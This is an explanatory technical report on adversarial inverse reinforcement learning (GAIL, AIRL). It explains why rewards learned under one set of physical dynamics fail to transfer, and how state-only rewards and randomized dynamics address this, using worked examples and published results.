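# Randomizing the dynamics during adversarial reward learning

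## What is randomized, and what is it meant to prevent?

Adversarial reward learning methods use recordings of an expert performing a task to infer what the expert is trying to achieve. They train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a learning program, and they turn the classifier's output into a reward for the program. The learned reward is useful because an engineer should be able to reuse it to train a new controller for a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. But the reward often depends partly on the physical conditions in which the expert worked, so it produces the wrong behaviour when masses, gravity or friction change. One way to try to prevent this is to vary those physical parameters at random during training, so that the reward must fit the task under many conditions.

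### States, actions, dynamics and rewards

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a controller in simulation to make a robot arm push a puck across a table. In this task, the state s is the 52 numbers the controller reads at one moment: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and motion of the puck. An action a is a set of seven target angles for the joints. The dynamics, or transition function, is the rule T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s. In a simulator, physical parameters such as the puck's mass and its friction against the table determine this rule.

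The reward is a number the arm receives at each step, here 0 if the puck is close enough to its target and −1 otherwise. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that maximizes the total reward over an episode, or one attempt at the task. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

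The reward for getting the puck onto the target doesn't depend on mass or friction, so it is right for both heavy and light pucks, even though the arm must push them differently. People want a learned reward to have the same property. It is easy to get when the task is simple enough for someone to write the reward by hand. Driving is harder, because even people who drive well couldn't write down a number for each thing they do at the wheel.

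Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward because they considered it, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). But recorded behaviour rarely identifies a single reward, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Some of these rewards are sensible only under the physics in which the expert acted.

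### The adversarial loop

Many older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms were also slow because they solved a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the candidate reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoided this by borrowing from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator improves by competing with a classifier. The method, GAIL, starts with a set of expert recordings and an untrained policy, then repeats four steps.

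1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it passes through and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator D(s,a) on a mixture of expert and learner data, so that its output moves towards 1 on the expert's state-action pairs and towards 0 on the learner's.
3. Convert that output into a reward, high where the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy a little on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to the first step.

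In one formula, the objective is

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

where the first average runs over the expert's pairs and the second over the learner's. The discriminator adjusts D to make the sum large, and the policy changes its behaviour to make it small. The labels here follow Lu and Tompson (2020), in *ADAIL*. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, with D high for the learner and log D as a cost, which is worth knowing for anyone who compares the papers line by line. They also included a bonus for randomness in the policy, but switched it on for only one of their nine tasks.

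If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the learner does, the best possible discriminator's output, D, is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. Lu and Tompson's conversion, −log(1 − D), gives that pair a reward of about 1.39. Another common conversion, log D − log(1 − D), gives log 3, or about 1.10. These rewards encourage the learner to visit the pair more often. As the learner's visit frequency approaches the expert's, D falls to 0.5 and the two rewards fall to about 0.69 and 0, respectively.

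The discriminator compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. These discounted frequencies are called the occupancy measure, and Ho and Ermon showed that GAIL drives the learner's occupancy measure towards the expert's. An occupancy measure depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, which causes many of the problems discussed in later sections. For example, the same push sends a light puck further than a heavy one, so the same policy visits different states depending on the puck's mass.

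GAIL copies behaviour well. On most of the simulated locomotion tasks in Ho and Ermon's paper, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance even from small sets of recordings. But it is a poor source of reusable rewards. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that when the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. The reward is then the same everywhere, so it cannot be used to train another robot.

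Their alternative, AIRL, keeps the four steps but changes the inside of the discriminator. AIRL's discriminator compares a learned score with the probability that the current policy gives to the action, so the score can still distinguish good actions from bad ones when the discriminator's output no longer does. AIRL also splits the score into g, the reward that the user extracts at the end, and h, which is meant to absorb shaping, the kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the training environment. The user can make g a state-only reward by restricting it to the current state. The reason to prefer AIRL is what the user can do with g afterwards, since these changes help little with plain copying. On a simulated four-legged "ant", AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359, while on the two-legged "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

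### Randomized dynamics, when the reward is known

Dynamics randomization was developed separately by researchers who already had a reward and wanted a policy that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real machine. Simulators get friction, delays and motor strength wrong, and a policy trained in one tends to exploit its errors. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace the remedy to 1995, when Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Later researchers randomized the simulator's own parameters. By 2015, Igor Mordatch and colleagues were planning a small humanoid robot's movements across a collection of slightly different physical models.

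Peng and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning with the puck-pushing arm. At the start of each episode, they drew new values for 95 parameters, μ, from a chosen distribution, and they trained the policy to maximize its expected return averaged over those draws. The mass of each link of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. Most parameters stayed fixed during an episode, but sensor noise and the delay between actions varied from step to step. Drawing once per episode is still the usual practice. Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification, but redrawing masses and sizes at every step would add a lot of variance and can make simulated objects jump about.

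The policy then ran on the real arm with no further training. A network with memory, which could infer the physics from how the puck had just responded, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A network trained without randomization failed all ten of its trials, but it also had no memory, so comparing the two slightly overstates the benefit of randomization. A fairer comparison is with a memoryless network trained under randomized dynamics, which succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. The samples are small, but the difference between 0% and 67% is hard to attribute to luck. The choice of parameters to randomize also mattered, since holding the puck's friction fixed in training reduced the success rate of the network with memory from 89% to 48%.

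Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start from the observation that policies often fail under dynamics unlike those they were trained on, and that domain randomization (which can vary things like lighting and camera position as well as dynamics) does not fully solve the problem.

In all this work the reward was known, and only the policy had to work under changing dynamics. Peng and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, and "puck on target" meant the same thing in every episode, whatever masses the simulator used.

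Adversarial reward learning has no such fixed reward, because it learns the reward from an expert's recordings. If the expert always pushed a heavy puck, a reward for hard shoves might explain the recordings about as well as a reward for getting the puck to its target. But an arm trained on the hard-shove reward with a light puck will learn to send the puck off the table. A reward like this is dynamics-specific, meaning that it accounts for the demonstrations under the training dynamics but leads to wrong behaviour under others. Training a policy on it across a thousand random pucks would not help, because the policy would only get better at shoving. The randomization has to affect the reward while it is being learned. The aim is a reward that remains correct under new physics, whatever policy someone later trains on it. How well this works depends heavily on where the expert's recordings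 come from.

### Whose dynamics vary?

In the first of two arrangements, the expert demonstrates under one set of dynamics and only the learner's simulator varies. Lu and Tompson's ADAIL uses this arrangement. They recorded 16 demonstrations for each task in a single source environment, which for the ant had a friction setting of 1 and no sideways gravity. They then trained the learner in simulators with friction from 0 to 4 and sideways gravity from −5 to 5, drawing new values for every rollout. ADAIL produces a policy that adapts to the dynamics it runs in, and it uses the discriminator only to train that policy, but the same set-up can be used directly in methods that keep the learned reward.

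Lu and Tompson observe that collecting demonstrations in many environments with known and controlled dynamics is often infeasible, so it is more practical to collect them in just one. A factory, for example, may have only one robot and one operator who knows the job. But then all the expert data come from one set of dynamics and most of the learner data come from others, so a discriminator can separate the two by recognizing the dynamics, regardless of how well the learner does the task. Lu and Tompson added a component to suppress this shortcut.

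In the second arrangement, an expert demonstrates under each sampled dynamics, and the learner trains in those same dynamics. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended AIRL this way. For each simulated robot, they prepared 20 versions in which the expert could demonstrate, with altered gravity and body features. The learner received demonstrations from five of them and had to learn a single reward for all five. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, used the same arrangement to train a single policy that imitates several experts, each specialized in its own environment, but they did not recover a reward.

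Here the discriminator can no longer identify the learner from the physics alone, provided that it compares expert and learner within the same environment. However, this requires more demonstrations from the expert. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that a human expert's time is harder to obtain than simulated practice, so drawing environments at random, which is a minor burden in ordinary reinforcement learning, can waste most of the expert's effort. Published experiments tend to obscure this problem. In Fu and colleagues' work, for instance, the "expert" is another program trained on the true reward, so a new demonstration takes only computing time.

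The demonstrations can also come from several environments while the learner practises in only one. Chae and colleagues tried this and found the resulting policy more robust than ordinary imitation but still unsatisfactory. They also distinguish the environment where the demonstrations are given, the one where the learner practises, and the one where it is finally tested. This report calls the dynamics of the first the source dynamics and those of the last the target dynamics. The designer chooses the dynamics of the practice environment.

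### Transferring a policy, transferring a reward

"It transfers" can refer to a policy or a reward. Transferring a policy means running the finished controller under the target dynamics, as Peng and colleagues did with their arm. Transferring a reward means carrying over only the reward and training a new policy on it under the target dynamics. This is more demanding because it requires a simulator of the target or a machine that can train there safely, but the new policy is free to behave in ways that nobody demonstrated.

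An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows why that freedom can matter. They learned a reward from an ant with four working legs, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy, trained on AIRL's state-only reward with the disabled body, scored 130.3. It turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, which it could not have learned by imitating the original gait. However, a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as high.

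Most of the evidence in the following sections rests on the re-optimization test, in which the experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch in different dynamics, and scores that policy with the true reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply it in ten test environments that the expert never entered, but they run the imitation methods' finished policies without retraining. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies it under perturbed physical parameters in five simulated tasks, and includes GAIL as a baseline by extracting a reward from its discriminator. Because scoring requires the true reward, nearly all such tests take place in simulation, on tasks where somebody could have written the reward by hand.

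A learned reward can score poorly on this test even when the dynamics stay the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the test without changing the dynamics, using rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of recordings. They found that a policy trained alongside the reward could do well while a fresh policy trained on the same frozen reward did badly. On the half-cheetah, training the original policy for longer during reward learning improved its performance but worsened that of the fresh policies. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the later data came almost entirely from good behaviour, so the reward had little training data from the states that an unskilled new policy visits. Adversarial methods risk the same problem, because their learner also behaves much like the expert late in training. Before attributing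 a failure to the change in dynamics, an experimenter should therefore also retrain a policy under the source dynamics to check that the reward works there.

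## Why do learned rewards fail under new dynamics, and when does a state-only reward fix it?

A reward that works under the source dynamics can fail under the target dynamics because demonstrations don't show whether the expert valued an action or the state it led to. For example, if the expert shoves a puck hard to get it to a target, a reward for hard shoves can fit the demonstrations just as well as a reward for getting the puck to the target.

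### How the physics gets into the reward

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r with

r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is called shaping. The agent gains extra reward for moving to states with higher Φ and loses reward for moving to states with lower Φ. Over an episode, these extra terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This shifts the total reward of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues add that, when the dynamics are unknown, shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. An algorithm that learns only from optimal behaviour therefore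 can't distinguish the true reward from its shaped versions unless we restrict the rewards it may consider.

The terms cancel no matter how the agent moves between states, so this kind of shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result for experts who sometimes choose the second-best action.

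The trouble starts when the reward doesn't take the next state as an input. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so that action a in state s always leads to the single state T(s,a). The shaped reward then becomes

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s),

which is a function of the state and action alone, with the source dynamics T built in. Under new dynamics T', the agent arrives at T'(s,a) but still collects the bonus for T(s,a). The terms no longer cancel, and the best policy can change.

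The problem remains when transitions are random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version, which replaces Φ(T(s,a)) with the average of Φ over the possible next states. They approach it from economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from their choices to predict what they would do under, for example, a different tax. There too, rewards that fit the recorded choices equally well can give different predictions once the transition probabilities change.

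### The two-exit example

A small invented example illustrates this, and later sections reuse it. An agent at a start state chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to exit B with probability p and to exit A otherwise, while action b leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. Each exit has only one action, which keeps the agent there. The reward is 0.2 per step at B and 0 at A, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of B is therefore 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, and the value of A is 0.

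The expert is a softmax expert, the kind AIRL assumes, who picks better actions more often but not always. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum running over the actions. The expert then chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). In the two-exit example, the log-odds of choosing a over b are

log [π(a)/π(b)] = d + x·v,

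where d is the difference between the rewards for the two actions themselves, v = γ(V_B − V_A) is the discounted difference in value between the exits, and x = 2p − 1 describes the dynamics. At x = 1, action a always leads to B. At x = −1 it always leads to A, and at x = 0 the two actions do the same thing. In truth the actions themselves pay nothing, so d = 0 and v = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Suppose the demonstrations come from x = 1, where the expert chooses a about 86% of the time (log-odds of 1.8). Any values of d and v that sum to 1.8 fit this behaviour perfectly. For three such pairs, the table gives the probability that an agent retrained in other dynamics chooses a.

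| Reward | x = 1 (source) | x = 0 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, v = 1.8 (true) | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| d = 0.9, v = 0.9 | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| d = 1.8, v = 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

At x = −1, an agent trained on the last reward walks to the worthless exit 86% of the time. It earns an average true reward of 0.26, compared with 1.54 for an agent trained on the true reward. This failure can't be predicted from the demonstrations, because all three rewards fit them exactly.

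The last reward is a shaped version of the true one, with the potential Φ equal to 2 at exit B and 0 elsewhere. Action a, which leads to B under the source dynamics, gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reward at B becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0. Shaping has therefore moved the whole reward from the exit to the action that used to lead there.

### What an unrestricted discriminator learns

Adversarial training doesn't choose among these rewards at random. If nothing restricts the learned score, it tends towards the worst of them. In the simplest version of AIRL, the discriminator is

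D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is the learned score and π is the current policy. The usual conversion, log D − log(1 − D), works out to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the learner maximizes f plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Training settles when the learner matches the expert and the best discriminator can do no better than 0.5 everywhere. For D to equal 0.5, exp f has to equal π. Since π is by then the expert's policy π_E, the score converges to

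f*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

For a softmax expert this equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with what the expert expects from that state. In the two-exit example at x = 1, the score is −0.15 for action a, −1.95 for action b and 0 at both exits, so the actions differ by 1.8 and the exits no longer differ. The last row of the table shows this case.

The advantage, log π_E, is a good reward for reproducing the demonstrations, but it is useless for transfer. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour without identifying what the behaviour was for. When a new softmax agent trains on log π_E under different dynamics, the value of each state is the log of the expert's summed action probabilities, which is log 1, or zero. Since every state has the same value, it makes no difference where an action leads, and the agent does best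 by repeating the expert's action probabilities, whatever the new dynamics. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, rewards of this kind mostly encouraged the new agent to mimic the expert.

### AIRL's remedy

The full version of AIRL gives the score a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

In this version g, the reward to be reused, depends only on the current state, and h has the form of a shaping term. The score needs h because it must still converge to log π_E, which differs between actions, and a function of the current state alone can't do that. The shaping term lets the score favour one action over another through the next state, while the restriction on g is needed to keep the reused reward from rewarding actions directly.

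In the two-exit example at x = 1, the expert has only one action at each exit, so the score there must be log 1 = 0. This gives g(A) = 0.1h(A) and g(B) = 0.1h(B). At the start state, the scores of the two actions must differ by 1.8, so 0.9(h(B) − h(A)) = 1.8 and h(B) − h(A) = 2. Therefore g(B) − g(A) = 0.2, which equals the true difference in reward between the exits. A new agent trained on g at x = −1 will correctly choose b.

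AIRL's shaping term can't separate reward from dynamics unless g is restricted to depend only on the state, though people who use AIRL sometimes treat it as if it could do so unaided. If g may also depend on the action, then for any h, setting g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + h(s) − γh(T(s,a)) fits the expert perfectly. For example, setting h = 0 everywhere puts the whole advantage into g.

Fu and colleagues support the design with two theorems about what they call disentangled rewards, meaning rewards that induce the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in question. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the source dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability, and that the algorithm has found some state-only reward r'(s) that makes the expert's policy optimal. It concludes that r' is disentangled for all dynamics. The proof begins from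 the fact that two rewards which explain the same softmax expert must satisfy

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s)

for some function f of the state (a different f from AIRL's score), where the average is over the next states that the chosen action can lead to. The equation has to hold for every action. Neither r'(s) nor r(s) changes with the action, so E[f(s')] can't change either. If this forces f to be constant, r' differs from r only by a constant, and adding the same number to every step changes no decision in a task that runs forever.

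Theorem 5.2 is the converse: if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too. Rewards that depend on the action can fail when the dynamics make all actions lead to the same state. The true reward then gives no reason to prefer one action to another, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them produces the wrong behaviour. As worded, the theorem also covers rewards that take the next state as an input, and for those it is too strong. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state but leads to the right policy under all dynamics, because its extra terms always cancel.

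A further theorem shows that if the dynamics are also deterministic and AIRL training reaches the optimal score, then g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists four restrictions behind this guarantee: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a condition on which states can reach which, and a training game that is exactly at its equilibrium. The last is not ensured because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, AIRL has no general guarantee of converging to a global optimum.

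### What decomposability requires

Decomposability, the least intuitive of these assumptions, requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under deterministic dynamics, the equation above implies that f takes the same value at any two states that share a predecessor. Since chains of such pairs connect all the states, f is constant.

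In one of Gleave and Toyer's examples, a two-state world where the agent must switch states at every step is not decomposable, because no state can lead to both. It becomes decomposable if the agent can also stay where it is. The same is true of another of their examples, a checkerboard grid on which every move takes the agent to a neighbouring square. Each square leads only to squares of the other colour, so no chain of links connects the two colours.

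A learned reward could include a bonus of 1 on every white square. Every path alternates between the colours, so every policy starting from a given square collects the same bonuses at the same times. The expert would behave identically with or without them, so AIRL cannot detect them. But if the target dynamics include a "stay" action, an agent trained on this reward may stop on a white square to keep collecting the bonus. A state-only reward can therefore explain the expert perfectly and still fail to transfer.

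The two-exit example also breaks the condition. The exits are linked through the start state, but the start state has no predecessor, so it isn't linked to any other state. AIRL therefore can't determine g there, only the difference between g and h. This is harmless if the agent never returns to the start, because the unknown amount is then the same in every episode. But if the target dynamics sometimes sent the agent back, an inflated g(start) could make returning there repeatedly score higher than reaching an exit.

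It is hard to know whether the condition holds in realistic tasks. Fu and colleagues state that all of their experimental environments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer report that they couldn't determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks, including tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most robot-locomotion experiments. In continuous physics the agent rarely reaches exactly the same state twice, so it isn't obvious how to apply the definition.

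### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the theory in three settings of increasing difficulty. The smallest used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for acting from one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while the version with action-dependent rewards recovered a shaped advantage, as the derivation predicts. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

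If those worlds had random transitions, as the description suggests, the deterministic theorem does not cover this result, but there is still reason to expect it. Comparing the four actions in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of f. When the transition probabilities are drawn at random, these equations will almost always force f to be constant.

In the second setting, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. It had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. New policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, also failed.

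On the disabled ant from the previous section, the hardest case, AIRL's state-only reward led to a score of 130.3. Restricting the reward to states doesn't fully explain that result, because Fu and colleagues also tried the restriction with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAN-GCL scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action-dependent one. It also did poorly on the original task, scoring 460.6 on the healthy ant compared with the expert's 1,537.9, and restricting the reward doesn't help if the method fails to learn the task in the first place.

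Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance in ordinary imitation tests without transfer. On the half-cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, less than half of the 1,839.8 that AIRL reached with an action-dependent reward. The gap was smaller on the healthy ant, 1,089.3 against 1,238.6.

It isn't clear why the disabled ant reached only 41% of the score possible with the true reward. Imperfect training may be one reason. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward can "forget" the feedback it gave earlier, less skilled versions of the policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues later documented a similar failure. To reduce this forgetting, Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 rounds of training in the discriminator's data. They also used a linear function for g and a neural network for h, which limits g's ability to fit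 quirks but also its ability to represent a complicated task.

The ant result is famous, but it has had less independent confirmation than one might expect. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. Its table of results on the disabled ant again lists 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. These numbers appear to have been copied, since a repeated experiment would hardly give identical scores, and the table's GAIL score, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze. The new results are 141.1 for the *f-IRL* method and 145.5 for an older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also with a state-only reward. AIRL and these two quite different methods all scored less than half of 315.5, so the shortfall is probably not peculiar to AIRL.

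Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on the standard, unmodified tasks but couldn't get it to work, even after a lot of tuning. Their version reached 19% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and about 1% or less on the other three robots. They replaced AIRL's original reinforcement learning algorithm with the newer soft actor-critic (SAC) to make the comparison with their own method fair.

### Does the fault lie with the reward or the training?

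That replacement may matter a good deal. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared SAC with proximal policy optimization (PPO). SAC reuses old experience and gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, while PPO learns only from the current policy's attempts. They used each algorithm both to learn the reward in the source environment and to train the new policy in the target. They tested three transfers between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training on it with SAC worked best overall and came close to what SAC achieved with the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, although SAC was the better algorithm for plain imitation.

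This finding is useful in practice and makes some published failures of AIRL hard to interpret, but its explanation is less settled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus, which they say leaves a trace of the source policy in the reward. However, their proof assumes an expert who maximizes reward alone, while AIRL's theory assumes one who also receives the entropy bonus. A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), attributes the effect mainly to noise from reusing old experience.

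Both papers also try to replace decomposability, which the follow-up calls overly restrictive, unintuitive and difficult to verify. They conclude that AIRL can recover a reward that transfers if the matrix P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The follow-up argues, modelling P as a random matrix, that large environments will nearly always meet this condition. In its simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, P − I had exactly one zero singular value, which gives it the required rank, and the rest were close to 1.

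The complaint about decomposability is fair, but the rank condition can't replace it. The two papers derive the rank condition by averaging the equation for r' over the expert's actions, which removes the useful information that came from comparing actions. For any γ below 1, the averaged equation has a solution f for every possible error in the reward, so it can't rule out any of them.

The rank test can pass even when the reward can't be recovered. In the two-state world where the agent can only go back and forth, the matrix P − I has rank 1, which equals |S| − 1, so the test passes. But the agent never has a choice, so its reward can't be inferred from its behavior. The test can also fail where recovery is possible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a three-state example in which the middle state leads to all three states with equal probability and the agent never leaves the outer two. This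 example is decomposable and fails the rank test, so they infer that AIRL can't recover the reward. But if the middle state has three actions, each of which always leads to a different state, then comparing the actions forces f to be equal at all three states, and the reward can be recovered.

The random-matrix argument is also a limited guide to robots because it assumes a system can jump from any state to any other, whereas a real leg or puck can only move to nearby states.

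### Random transitions

Random transitions cause two separate problems for AIRL, and the two-exit example shows both. At p = 0.5 the two actions have the same effect, so the expert chooses each half the time whatever the exits' rewards are. The exits still count as linked because the start state can lead to either, but this link gives no information about their rewards. Fu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 5.1 infers equal values of f from equal averages of f, which is valid only if each action has a single outcome. Gleave and Toyer therefore restate the theorem for deterministic dynamics only.

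Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a version that covers random transitions. They show that a condition similar to decomposability is necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant, provided that the dynamics are deterministic or the actions are varied enough. "Varied enough" means that there are at least as many actions as possible next states, with linearly independent transition probabilities. In the two-exit example, the start state has two actions and two possible next states, and their probabilities are linearly independent at every p except 0.5. At p = 0.51, the behaviour therefore determines the difference in reward between the exits in principle, but the expert's preference would be so slight that measuring it would take a very large number of demonstrations.

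The other problem is specific to AIRL's discriminator. At p = 0.75 the expert chooses action a 71% of the time, so the ideal score is −0.34 for a and −1.24 for b. But both actions sometimes lead to B, and the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) is the same whichever action led there, so it can't equal both numbers. Fu and colleagues treat the score in such cases as a noisy estimate of the advantage, correct on average but not for each transition. That may be good enough in practice, but the guarantee of exact recovery no longer applies.

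One response is to put a learned transition model inside the shaping term, as in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024). The score can differ between actions again if it uses the average of h over the possible next states. At p = 0.75, an accurate model would restore the correct difference of 0.2 between the exits. Errors in the model would affect the reward and performance, and the paper derives bounds on both effects.

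### When the reward can't be state-only

The most restrictive assumption is often the first, that the true reward depends only on the state. Many robot tasks penalize effort, which depends on the action. Rawat and Rust think AIRL's assumptions rarely hold in economics, where people's rewards usually depend on their actions.

Recent applications have often dropped the state-only restriction. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) returns to action-dependent rewards because the state-only form needs the actual next state, which isn't available in many settings without a faithful simulator. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses AIRL to infer the goals of groups of households, with a reward that depends on the state and action plus a shaping term. It acknowledges that this does not identify a unique reward. Such a reward may still help describe how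 households behave now, but using it to predict their behaviour under different conditions is riskier, because rewards that fit the current data equally well can then give different predictions.

An action-dependent reward can still be recovered from a single environment if something else fixes the shaping. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of serialized-fiction readers, who can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues assume that stopping gives zero reward and leads to a final state worth zero. AIRL's score for stopping is then −h(s), which must equal the log of the probability that the reader stops. If 10% of readers stop at an episode, h at that episode is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Once h is known at every episode, the reward for reading on follows by subtraction.

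This approach requires knowing the reward for one action in every state. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its predictions under new conditions may be wrong. Putting down the book is an action with a known reward, but a robot arm has no natural equivalent. Watching the expert under several sufficiently different dynamics is another way to pin down the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea.

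## Why can several dynamics rule out rewards that one cannot?

If a learned reward depends on the physics of one environment, predictions based on it will usually be wrong about what the expert would do in another. If the expert also demonstrates in the second environment, the learner can compare these predictions with the expert's behavior and discard the rewards that led to wrong ones. The argument for training a reward across many dynamics depends on this comparison.

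### A second set of demonstrations in the two-exit example

In the two-exit example, the expert's log-odds of choosing action a over action b are d + x·v. This is a straight line in x, where the intercept d comes from the actions' own rewards and the slope v comes from the exits. Demonstrations at x = 1 give only one point on the line, at a height of 1.8, and infinitely many lines pass through that point.

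Now suppose the same expert also demonstrates at x = −1, where the exits are reversed. The expert chooses a only 14% of the time there, which is a log-odds of −1.8. The learner has two equations:

d + v = 1.8
d − v = −1.8

Adding them gives 2d = 0, so d = 0 and v = 1.8, which is the true reward. Of the three rewards in the previous section's table, only the true one predicts the 14%, so the new demonstrations rule out the other two.

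The example is unusually easy because the exits' values don't depend on x. In most tasks, changing the dynamics changes the value of nearly every state, so each new environment adds unknowns as well as equations.

### The rewards that fit both experts

Shaping leaves the behaviour of a softmax (or entropy-regularized) expert unchanged, so under dynamics T every reward of the form

r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

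fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward r does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that no other reward fits. A simple count makes this plausible. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The expert's policy supplies |S| × (|A| − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves |S| free numbers, one value of Φ for each state.

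The possible changes γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) form a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane through the origin. Changing the dynamics changes the averages over next states, which tilts the plane. A false reward can fit the experts under both T₁ and T₂ only if its difference from the true reward lies in both planes. In other words, there must be functions Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that

γE_T₁[Φ₁(s')] − Φ₁(s) = γE_T₂[Φ₂(s')] − Φ₂(s)

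for every state and action. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it the same way: the reward is unidentifiable if one shaping function under the first dynamics and another under the second can produce identical rewards. Two different planes through the origin of ordinary space meet only in a line, and here too the intersection is usually much smaller than either subspace.

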